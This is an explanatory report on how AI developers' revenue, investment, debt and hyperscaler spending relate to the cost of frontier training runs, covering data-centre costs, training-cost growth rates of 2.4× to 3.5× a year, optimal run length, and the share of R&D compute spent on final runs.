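# AI investment, spending and revenue, and whether they bound the cost of training frontier models

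## What a bound on training spending means

Training an AI model means running a very large calculation on specialised chips, usually for weeks or months, to adjust the model's internal numbers until it handles text, code and other data well. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day. Their money comes from customers, from the cash of large technology companies, and from investors and lenders who expect revenue to arrive later. All of these sources are finite, but it is less clear whether any of them will run out before developers reach the size of training run they want. The answer depends partly on what "limit" means.

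A bound on training spending would matter because progress in AI has relied heavily on scale. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Better chips explain only part of that growth, since the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen about 49% a year since 2023. Higher spending explains most of the rest. If budgets stopped growing, training compute could still rise for a while through better chips and longer runs, but probably at nowhere near fivefold a year. Forecasts of capability that extend the old trend would then be too high unless better algorithms made up the difference. Some AI laws also attach duties to any model trained with more than a set number of FLOP (single arithmetic operations), and training budgets affect how many developers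 can afford to cross that threshold and how soon.

### From a customer's dollar to a chip

Anthropic is the easiest developer to follow because in October 2026 it published a prospectus, the document that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. In the second quarter of 2026, it had $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). In the third quarter, revenue was $17.0 billion (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026), and compute and infrastructure spending was nearly $10 billion (Epoch AI, *The finances of AI*). Computing therefore took about 48% of revenue in the second quarter and nearly 60% in the third.

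That computing is used for inference and R&D. Inference means running a finished model to answer users or do work for them. R&D compute covers everything that goes into making models: experiments, synthetic data (training material that other models generate), unreleased models, and the final training run, which produces a released model. A final run includes pre-training, in which the model learns from a huge body of data, and post-training, in which the developer shapes its skills and behaviour. R&D compute and inference together make up the developer's compute budget for the year. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI puts R&D compute at $4.1 billion and other computing at $2.7 billion, out of $9.7 billion in total expenses, based on press reports of the company's own projections. Only part of the $4.1 billion went into final runs.

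Revenue for these companies is often given as an annualised figure, called a run rate. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) defines it as recent revenue extrapolated to a year, and puts OpenAI's at over $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year before. When a company is growing this fast, its run rate is far above the cash it has taken in. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue annualises to about $68 billion, while its revenue from January to September was $33.2 billion, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). A run rate is a fair guide to what a developer might afford next year if sales hold up, but it overstates what the developer could have paid for last year.

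Investors' money goes directly to the developer in exchange for shares, or for notes that convert into shares, and the developer can spend it on anything. Much of this money is still unspent. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic has raised $141 billion and has $131 billion on hand.

Lenders' money may never pass through the developer. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to a company that exists only for that transaction. The company buys racks of TPUs, Google's AI chips, and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt. Other single-purpose companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build five data centres for the same expansion. Lenders therefore fund the chips and buildings up front, and money from customers repays them over several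 years.

More commonly the developer rents from a hyperscaler, one of the largest data centre owners (Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle). The hyperscaler's spending on chips, buildings and power equipment is capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on assets that last for years. It pays for these first from operating cash flow, the cash its business generates before capex. What remains after capex is free cash flow. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the five companies' combined capex was on course to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. After that point their combined free cash flow would be negative, and they would have to fund further growth from savings, debt or new shares.

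Accounting profit is a poor substitute for any of these cash measures. Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, yet Mowshowitz reports a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion over the same period. The loss came from a rise in the company's value, which forced it to revalue its convertible notes.

The money in this chain is hard to add up for two reasons. First, the same firms appear at several points. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute, compete with it, own stakes in it and buy its products, as Forlini points out. A dollar that Google invests in Anthropic can come back to Google as rent for chips, so anyone who sums revenue, investment and hyperscaler cash to get "the money available for AI" will count some dollars twice. Second, developers often have to buy capacity before they know what demand will be. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains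 that excess capacity reduces their margins and a shortage sends customers to rivals.

### One run, several prices

The chain ends at a data centre, so the cost of one is the natural unit for what follows. The industry measures data centres by electrical capacity, and one gigawatt is roughly what a million US homes draw. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. The estimate is for a data centre that is owned by a US hyperscaler, draws power from the grid and uses only Nvidia's GB200 servers. Electricity costs little by comparison, at about $0.6 billion a year when calculated from Epoch AI's inputs (8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, equipment running at 71% of capacity, and 14% extra for cooling and other overheads).

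Other estimates of the up-front cost differ by tens of billions of dollars. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an Investing.com article, reports estimates of about $35 billion from the brokerage Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia. Bernstein suggests that Nvidia's is higher because it was probably looking ahead to later, more expensive chips. That seems at least partly right, since a Foxconn estimate for Nvidia's next generation, reported in Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, is also well above $38 billion. Epoch AI had earlier estimated $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware. The figures also depend a little on which power is counted. The $38 billion is per gigawatt of computing equipment. Measured against the power of the whole site, including cooling, it would be closer to $33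 billion per gigawatt.

Suppose a final training run fills this data centre for three months. A developer that builds the data centre for the run must spend $38 billion up front, while one that already owns it would count only three months' worth of its cost. The standard way to convert the purchase price into a yearly cost is to multiply it by r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n), where r is the annual cost of capital and n is the number of years the asset lasts. The result covers the asset's depreciation and a return on the money tied up in it. Epoch AI calculates a factor of 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer. With running costs added, the gigawatt data centre costs $8.5 billion a year, or about $2.1 billion for the run.

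A developer that rents computing pays the owner's costs plus a margin. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Oracle strike $300B cloud computing deal to power AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years, with 4.5 gigawatts of capacity to come. That is about $13 billion per gigawatt-year, though the true price would be higher if the capacity arrives gradually. A forum post, *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025), estimates that a contract for Google's chips is worth perhaps $12 billion a year for 1.2 gigawatts, or $10 billion per gigawatt-year. Both rough figures are above the owner's $8.5 billion, as expected.

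| How the developer pays | Yearly basis | Cost of a three-month run on one gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the data centre outright | none; the full price falls due | $38 billion |
| Rents it for the run | $10–13 billion | $2.5–3.3 billion |
| Owns it and charges the run for its share | $8.5 billion | $2.1 billion |

The last row depends a good deal on how long the computing equipment is assumed to last, and nobody yet knows how long the current chips will stay worth running. The yearly cost is about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven, so the same run on the same machines costs anywhere from $1.8 billion to $3.3 billion.

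GPT-4 shows the same gap between buying hardware and using it. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the hardware used to train OpenAI's model cost $800 million to acquire, while the amortised cost of the run, including energy, was $40 million. Amortised cost is the part of the purchase price that a run uses up. The paper bases it on falling resale value. Hardware keeps about 72% of its value after a year, because newer chips offer more for the money. For short runs, the amortised hardware cost is roughly 0.32 × the hardware's value at the start × the run's length in years, so three months on new machines would use up about 8% of the price. Pricing runs at public cloud rates instead gave figures about twice as high on average. According to the paper, that method probably overstates what frontier developers pay, since they own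 their hardware or have private rental deals.

Cottier and colleagues recommend using amortised cost to study the economics of training and deploying models over time, and acquisition cost to study the capital needed to enter the field. Both matter for a bound on spending. Somebody has to put up the $38 billion acquisition cost for the run to happen, but it need not be the developer, and the data centre will serve many other runs and customers afterwards. The developer's own budget has to cover only the amortised cost of $2–3 billion.

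### Ceilings, lower bounds and forecasts

A hard ceiling on spending is the point where a developer cannot get more money on any terms. This point must exist because the world's savings are finite, but it is hard to observe because raising money usually gets more expensive before it becomes impossible. In the TPU deal, most of the lenders had first claim on repayment and a guarantee from the chip company Broadcom, and they accepted 5.75% interest or less. The lenders with neither protection wanted 8.5%, but they still lent $4.5 billion.

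A soft ceiling is the point past which more spending would lose money in expectation. Staying below it can require a lot of revenue. Williams (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the cost of the computing it has already promised to buy. A developer can go past a soft ceiling, by mistake or on purpose, and the consequences are gradual. One analyst whom MarketWatch quotes would cut his valuation of Anthropic from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion if it spent over $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 without the revenue to match. The ceiling also moves whenever people revise their expectations of future revenue, which in this industry happens every quarter or so.

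A lower bound is an amount that developers can certainly reach. Anthropic's $131 billion would buy three one-gigawatt data centres outright, so it can spend at least roughly that much, even though $69.8 billion of payments on existing contracts fall due by the end of September 2027. Those payments are also for computing and infrastructure, some of which will train models. A forecast is a judgement of what developers will in fact spend. Cottier and colleagues extended their cost trend to forecast that the largest run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Their forecast did not imply that a $5 billion run was out of reach, though people quite often read such trend lines as ceilings.

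A developer spends the smallest of three amounts: what it can raise, what it thinks is worth spending, and what suppliers can deliver. Its spending is therefore a lower bound on all three, but spending alone does not show which one was the limit. Comparing Anthropic's nearly $10 billion of quarterly compute spending with its cash reserves suggests that, in late 2026, its spending was not limited by how much it could raise.

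A limit on dollars is also distinct from a limit on computing power, because the price of compute changes and can rise over short periods. Prices per GPU-hour (one AI chip for one hour) rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so a fixed budget bought nearly a quarter less time. Anthropic's third-quarter bill included $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which the company told investors "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals, as Rijo reports. Prices can vary even for one chip in one week. In mid-October, Nvidia's H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

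In the short run, spending more hardly eases some physical limits. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Electricity is a small part of the cost, but a country may not have enough of it. Thirty gigawatts would be around a quarter of Japan's generating capacity and 90% of Britain's, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

The binding constraint is the limit that a developer reaches first, and informed people disagree about which limit that is. Epoch AI argues that finance is unlikely to be the binding constraint in the near term, because lenders put up nearly $50 billion for an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. The Information, a technology news site, took the opposite view when it introduced a panel of executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, saying that capital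 rather than compute has become the main bottleneck. Both could be true, because those three companies have to raise money without a parent of Google's size, whereas most of the debt behind Anthropic's expansion carries some promise of support from Broadcom or Google.

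## What frontier training runs cost and how fast the cost has grown

Frontier developers almost never publish what a training run cost. Outsiders estimate it from the amount of computing used, which they usually have to estimate too. The best guide to the scale of recent runs is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and which Epoch AI estimates cost $490 million to train. Most such estimates use one short formula, and errors in its inputs carry over into the growth rates that people calculate from the results.

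### From FLOP to dollars

The formula, as given by Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, is:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak chip speed is the maximum number of FLOP a chip can perform each second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chip reaches in practice, which is well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. Multiplying peak speed by utilisation and by the 3,600 seconds in an hour gives the useful FLOP in one chip-hour.

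Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common number format for training. At 30% utilisation, one chip does about 1.1×10^18 useful FLOP an hour, so the run would take about 460 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $0.9 billion.

This is nearly double Epoch AI's own figure, because Epoch AI used a lower estimate of chip-hours. It estimated 246 million H100-hours from what xAI had disclosed about the previous model, Grok 3, and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled up. To fit 5×10^26 FLOP into that time, the chips would have to run at about 57% of their 16-bit peak. Typical utilisation in large runs is 30–50%, according to *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its database of AI models. xAI may have done part of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster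 but less precise. Denain and Wu give a similar chip's speed in that format as 1.5×10^15 FLOP per second, which would bring utilisation down to 37%, within the typical range. The FLOP estimate may also be too high, or the estimate of hours too low. Epoch AI describes xAI's public statements as "often vague", so $0.5 billion and $0.9 billion are both reasonable estimates given the limited evidence.

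Epoch AI priced the run in two ways. It multiplied the hours by a rental price of $1.90–2.20, and it added up the chips' loss of value and the electricity. Both methods gave $490 million. This agreement gives some support to the hourly price, but it does not test the number of hours, which both methods share. Electricity was a small part of the total, at $25–62 million for 310 gigawatt-hours priced at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

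The table changes one input of the $0.9 billion example at a time.

| Change to the worked example | Cost of the run |
|---|---|
| None | $0.9 billion |
| FLOP three times lower or higher | $0.3–2.8 billion |
| Utilisation of 50% or 15% | $0.6–1.9 billion |
| Price of $1.50 or $3.00 per chip-hour | $0.7–1.4 billion |
| 8-bit arithmetic throughout, at 1.5×10^15 FLOP per second | $0.6 billion |
| Half of the FLOP in reinforcement learning, at 10% utilisation | $1.9 billion |

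The last row matters more each year. Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to good answers. This requires the model to generate a lot of text, which uses the chips much less efficiently than pre-training does. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15–35% for pre-training. For reinforcement learning they give 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix, which suggests that people outside the companies know little about the true figure. Two runs with the same FLOP can therefore differ in cost by a factor of two or more.

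A cost estimate also has to use the price and speed of the same chip. SpaceX, which now develops Grok, rents computing to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 puts the number of Nvidia chips in the agreement at about 325,000 in *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). If both figures describe the same contract, Anthropic pays about $5.30 per chip-hour. That is far above the $2.74 at which H100s rented in October 2026, probably because many of the chips are newer and faster. Combining the $5.30 price with the speed of an H100 would badly overstate the cost of a run.

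### How outsiders estimate the FLOP

FLOP has the widest error of the inputs in the table, and Epoch AI estimates it in three ways. It prefers to count operations when the developer has disclosed enough. For standard language models, the count is roughly 6 × the number of parameters (the model's internal numbers) × the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about four more. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, so Epoch AI's figure of 3.8×10^25 FLOP corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens. Many recent models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula includes only the active ones.

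When the developer has disclosed the hardware instead, Epoch AI estimates compute by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, each chip's peak speed and an assumed utilisation rate. When it knows almost nothing about the training run, it estimates compute from how much other models needed to reach similar benchmark scores. This last method is the weakest for studying costs, because better data or algorithms raise a model's scores without raising its cost, so an efficient model can look like an expensive one.

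Epoch AI gives each estimate an error band, ranging from a factor of three either way to a factor of about 31. GPT-4, the usual starting point for claims about how fast costs have grown, is in the widest band because its figure comes from second-hand reports.

### The largest known run

Epoch AI names Grok 4 as the largest known training run, and its cost table has no later entry. Grok 4 is very unlikely to be the largest run carried out by December 2026. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Four companies share the site, but even a quarter of it, running at 30% utilisation for three months, would deliver about 8.6×10^26 FLOP, or 1.7 times Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute.

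Grok 5 is the obvious candidate for a new record. Musk said in April 2026 that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, though 新智元 reports that Grok 5 had not appeared by early December. Estimating the cost from these parameter counts would also require the number of active parameters and the amount of training data.

### The founding study

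The 2024 paper by Cottier and colleagues is the standard reference on the growth of training costs. Its first version covered up to 45 models, each among the ten with the most training compute at its release. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of the final training run had grown 2.4× a year since 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0× to 3.1×. A later revision used 41 models and reached the same central estimate, with a 90% interval of 2.0× to 2.9×.

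The paper uses three costing methods. The main one adds the amortised cost of the hardware to the cost of electricity. Another multiplies chip-hours by cloud rental prices, which gives higher costs but almost the same growth rate (Cottier and colleagues give 2.5× a year in the revision). An error that raises every model's estimated cost by the same proportion, such as a price that is always too high, does not change the growth rate.

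The remaining method covers the whole development of a model, including experiments and staff. It takes much more work, so in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) applied it only to GPT-3, GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. They found that hardware accounted for 47–67% of development cost, staff for 29–49% and energy for 2–6%. The staff figure includes company shares, which are hard to value. The cost of the final training run alone, which excludes staff, was on average 44% AI chips, 29% the rest of the servers, 17% the network between servers and 9% energy.

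The formula leaves out staff costs, so it understates what a new model costs to develop. It is unclear by how much today. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the number of credited contributors rose from 25 to 284, while the hardware cost of development rose from $4 million to $90 million. Cottier and colleagues warn against projecting the staff share forward from so few models.

### 2.4× or 3.5× a year

In November 2026, Epoch AI said on its trends dashboard that training costs were growing 3.5× a year, though its separate page on training costs still lists 2.4×. Starting from $490 million for Grok 4 in July 2025, the largest run in December 2026 would cost about $1.7 billion at 2.4× a year and about $2.9 billion at 3.5×.

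Epoch AI does not explain on the dashboard how it calculated the higher rate of 3.5×, but it probably derived the rate from the growth in training compute. Training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and dividing that by the 1.49× yearly gain in chip performance per dollar gives 3.4×. Cottier and colleagues instead fitted a line to the estimated costs of individual models.

The estimated growth rate also depends on the period and models chosen. The older study starts in 2016 and includes systems for images and games. It also includes many Google models that ran on TPUs, and the researchers had to guess what those chips cost because Google does not sell them. Without the TPU models, the revised growth rate is 3.0× a year. Unusually high early values can also flatten a trend line. When Epoch AI fitted a trend to training compute, it left out two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing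 system, because they distorted the result. Both are in the cost table, at $500,000 and $600,000 in 2017, far above most other models of the time.

The record holders alone support a rate between the two. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-3 cost $2 million in 2020, GPT-4 $40 million in 2023 and Grok 4 $500 million in 2025. Cost therefore grew about 2.9× a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 3.0× a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. But an error in one model's estimated cost can change these rates substantially. If the Grok 4 figure were wrong by a factor of three, the second rate could be anything from 1.9× to 4.8×.

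The lower rate is also hard to reconcile with fivefold yearly growth in compute. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) multiplied spending growth of about 2.6× a year by a 1.35× yearly gain in FLOP per dollar and got compute growth of only 3.5× a year. For compute to grow 5× a year while spending grew 2.4×, FLOP per dollar would have had to double every year, and chip prices don't show nearly that much improvement over the whole period. Higher utilisation and faster number formats could account for part of the gap.

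Company accounts offer a rough check that does not depend on FLOP estimates. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that total compute spending has grown about 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. These totals include inference and experiments, so they could grow this fast even if the cost of single runs did not, but they show that compute budgets have kept pace with the higher rate. For frontier language models since 2020, 3× to 3.5× a year seems the most defensible range, and 2.4× is better used for the longer history of large models in general.

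### More chips, longer runs, better chips

Training compute can grow because developers use more chips, run them for longer or use faster ones. Epoch AI measured each of these for leading models since 2018. The last column of the table applies the same proportions to a year in which compute grows fivefold.

| Source of growth | Measured growth per year | Share of the total | Contribution to a 5× year |
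|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 40% | 1.9× |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 33% | 1.7× |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 27% | 1.5× |

Utilisation has risen too, by perhaps 1.1× a year, but Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models and left it out. Among the five largest models at any time, extra chips account for nearly half of the growth.

A faster chip lowers the cost of a FLOP only if its price rises less than its speed. That has mostly happened so far, since performance per dollar has improved about as fast as performance per chip. A fivefold increase in compute has therefore required about 3.4 times as much spending on chips and hours, with better price-performance accounting for the remaining factor of 1.5. But Epoch AI found that price-performance was almost flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation after the H100. A training run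 just before such a change costs far more per FLOP than one just after it.

### Why runs beyond nine months do not pay

Training runs cannot usefully keep getting longer, because chips and algorithms improve while a run is under way. For a fixed release date, starting earlier gives a developer more chip-time but commits it to older methods and hardware. If methods and hardware together improve by a factor of g a year, a run of L years delivers an effective amount of computing proportional to L × g^(−L), which is largest when L = 1/ln(g). Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3× a year and hardware 1.35×. That makes g about 4.05 and the best length 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which is Epoch AI's central estimate. Its uncertainty range is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

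Extending a training run beyond 8.6 months brings no benefit, even if the extra time is free. In the same model, a six-month run achieves 94% of the maximum with 70% of the chip-time of an 8.6-month run, and a three-month run achieves 67% with 35%. For a developer that pays for its chips, the most economical run is therefore probably several months shorter than 8.6 months.

The best length for a training run also depends on how fast algorithms improve. If they improved 10× a year, it would fall to under five months. Growing budgets would shorten it too, since a developer that waits to start can afford a bigger cluster. Epoch AI left this budget effect out of its main estimate because developers can probably add new chips during a run.

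Epoch AI found that frontier language models' training time has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020, and that it would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. The later end looks more plausible. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs last three to four months. If they grew 1.4× a year from there, they would not reach the limit until 2029 or early 2030. Developers may also have already stopped lengthening their largest runs because the extra months are poor value.

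Once runs stop getting longer, if developers keep adding chips at the old rate, growth in compute falls from 5× to about 3.6× a year, and growth in the cost of a run falls from 3.5× to about 2.5×. To keep compute growing fivefold, they have to add chips 1.4 times faster each year than before. The amortised cost of the run is then about the same as for a longer run, because the number of chip-hours is the same, but the up-front cost is higher. The value of the hardware needed for the largest run would have to grow by about 3.5× a year, compared with the 2.5× that Cottier and colleagues found in the past. A limit on run length would therefore put more pressure on the supply of capital and the size of data centres, or push developers to spread a run across several sites.

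### Gaps in the record

All of these growth rates are based on models with public information, which now exclude much of the frontier. Epoch AI says that several developers released too little information for it to estimate training compute directly, so it had to infer the figure from performance. Its counts of models above a given compute threshold include only announced models whose compute it can estimate. If developers are most secretive about their largest runs, as seems likely, the recorded trend will be too low in recent years. It could also miss runs that never led to a released model.

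The recent disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic are less helpful on cost than they might seem. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026, gives OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki wrote that the decision to publish took some thought because competitors can see from the figures where OpenAI stands. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and remarked that labs "rarely share this kind of data".

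Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger runs probably explain some of this, but better algorithms also lower the loss, so nobody can convert the curve into dollars without more data. As Kaplan points out, pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, so it would not reflect a shift of spending towards post-training.

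The same shift complicates Epoch AI's cost series. Its database has a separate column for the compute used in fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, but the line between fine-tuning and the main run depends partly on how developers describe their work. This can lead to mismatched entries. For example, the cost table lists Google's FLAN 137B at 2.0×10^24 FLOP and $200,000, but lists Google's PaLM, which used only slightly more compute, at $3 million. The most likely explanation is that the FLAN cost covers only the last stage of training, while the FLOP figure covers all of it.

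Developers also did not follow the trend smoothly. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 disappointed many people in February 2025. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI itself thought the model was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. gw says it was common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years before its breakthrough in early 2026. In both cases the obstacle seems to have been technical, in that the larger run failed or did not improve the model enough to justify its cost. A pause in the cost trend is therefore weak evidence that developers have run out of money.

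## How much of a developer's compute budget goes into one training run

Company accounts record what a developer spends on all of its computing, and the run that produces a new model takes only a small part of that. A short formula converts a limit on the company's finances into a limit on a training run:

cost of the largest run = compute budget × R&D share × largest run's share of R&D compute

The R&D share is the fraction of the year's compute budget spent on making models. The last factor is the fraction of R&D compute used for the year's most expensive final run. For example, a developer that spends $10 billion on compute in a year, with 60% going to R&D and 8% of that to its largest final run, spends $480 million on the run. The budget consists mostly of rent and other yearly charges, so the result is comparable with the amortised cost of a run.

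Outsiders know the compute budget best, since Anthropic has now published its own to the nearest million dollars. They have rough estimates of R&D's share of the compute budget for a handful of companies, and very little information about the largest run's share of R&D compute.

### Research and inference

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for R&D and $2.7 billion on computing for inference in 2025, which puts R&D's share at 60%. It derived the inference figure from reported revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. It assumed that those costs were all computing. Epoch AI calls the estimates "somewhat speculative", but the total fits the company's later filing. Anthropic spent $4.4 billion on computing in the first nine months of 2025, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile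 of the company. A total of $6.8 billion for the year would mean about $2.4 billion in the last quarter, a plausible rise from an average of $1.5 billion in the first three quarters.

Computing cost Anthropic $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of this spending went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers. If nearly all the spending that didn't go to serving customers went to R&D, then R&D's share was about two thirds.

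| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | under $3.0 billion | roughly two thirds |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

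MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers with little revenue, so they had few customers to serve. The OpenAI figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which also reports that OpenAI's R&D share was higher in 2024.

Growing demand should lower the share of compute spending that goes to R&D, since serving more customers takes more chips, and this happened at OpenAI in 2025. The company plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies that the 2025 budget was about $17 billion. Half of that, a little over $8 billion, went to R&D, about 1.7 times the roughly $5 billion spent in 2024. Since R&D's share of the budget still fell, spending on inference must have grown faster.

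A developer's R&D share doesn't necessarily fall as its sales rise. Anthropic's revenue was 14 times higher in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025, yet its R&D share seems to have held steady or risen. This is because each dollar spent on inference computing brought in more than $5.40 of revenue in the first half of 2026, up from about $1.70 in 2025. Cheaper serving and customers' willingness to pay more for better models could both have contributed. Part of the change may also be an artefact of comparing press reports with audited categories.

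Nobody outside Anthropic knows how its computing spending was split between R&D and serving customers in the third quarter of 2026, when computing rose to 58% of revenue. Sacra cautions that revenue per dollar of compute mixes the cost of serving customers with other spending, so the change in that ratio cannot show whether the extra chips went to research or to serving customers. About half of the quarter's computing bill was for expensive short-term capacity, which Anthropic plans to replace with cheaper long-term capacity, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). If customers' requests ran mainly on the short-term chips, R&D's share of the spending was smaller than its share of the computing power.

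### Final runs within R&D

The main evidence on how developers divide their R&D compute is a March 2026 study by Denain and Wu for Epoch AI. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and only about $0.5 billion of it on the final runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. That estimate covered one company in one year, which could easily be unusual. Denain and Wu repeated the calculation for MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

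They compared each company's spending over one year with the models it released in the year starting one quarter later, because a developer pays for a model's computing some months before release. For MiniMax, they compared spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models released in 2025. They took each model's training FLOP from Epoch AI's database and converted it to dollars with the cost formula from the previous section. When a company released both a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, they counted the shared training once.

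The conversion requires a utilisation rate and a chip price, which neither company had disclosed. Denain and Wu therefore used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. Across 50,000 draws, 80% of the pre-training utilisation rates fell between 15% and 35%, and 80% of the prices fell between $1.50 and $3.00 per chip-hour. They also drew a model's FLOP count from a range when it was uncertain. Each draw used the same utilisation rate and price for all of a company's models, because they assumed that these mostly reflect market conditions at the time. Errors in utilisation or price therefore do not average out across models.

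| Developer | R&D compute spending | Share in final runs (median) | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

All three companies spent most of their R&D compute on work other than the final training runs of released models, even though OpenAI's budget was more than 20 times larger than either of the others. The exact percentages are much less certain, because the uncertainty in utilisation and price alone gives each estimate a 90% interval of about a factor of two in either direction.

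MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on the training cost of one video model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. This share is somewhat too low, because they removed Hailuo's final runs from the calculation but could not remove the experiments behind them.

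The spending figures are also inconsistent. Epoch AI's page on company spending lists $142 million of R&D compute for MiniMax over nine months, almost exactly what Denain and Wu give for twelve. If the nine-month figure is right, MiniMax spent more over the full year, and the share in final runs was below 22.6%. For Z.ai, combining the two sources would imply spending of only $33 million in the second half of 2024 and then $183 million in the next six months. Z.ai's total also excludes computing on hardware it owns, which would make its share in final runs look too high.

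The one-quarter lag matters more for a company that is growing fast. If spending triples every year, moving the window by one quarter changes the estimated share by about a third. If the true lag is longer, the same spending should be matched with later and probably larger models, so the share would be higher.

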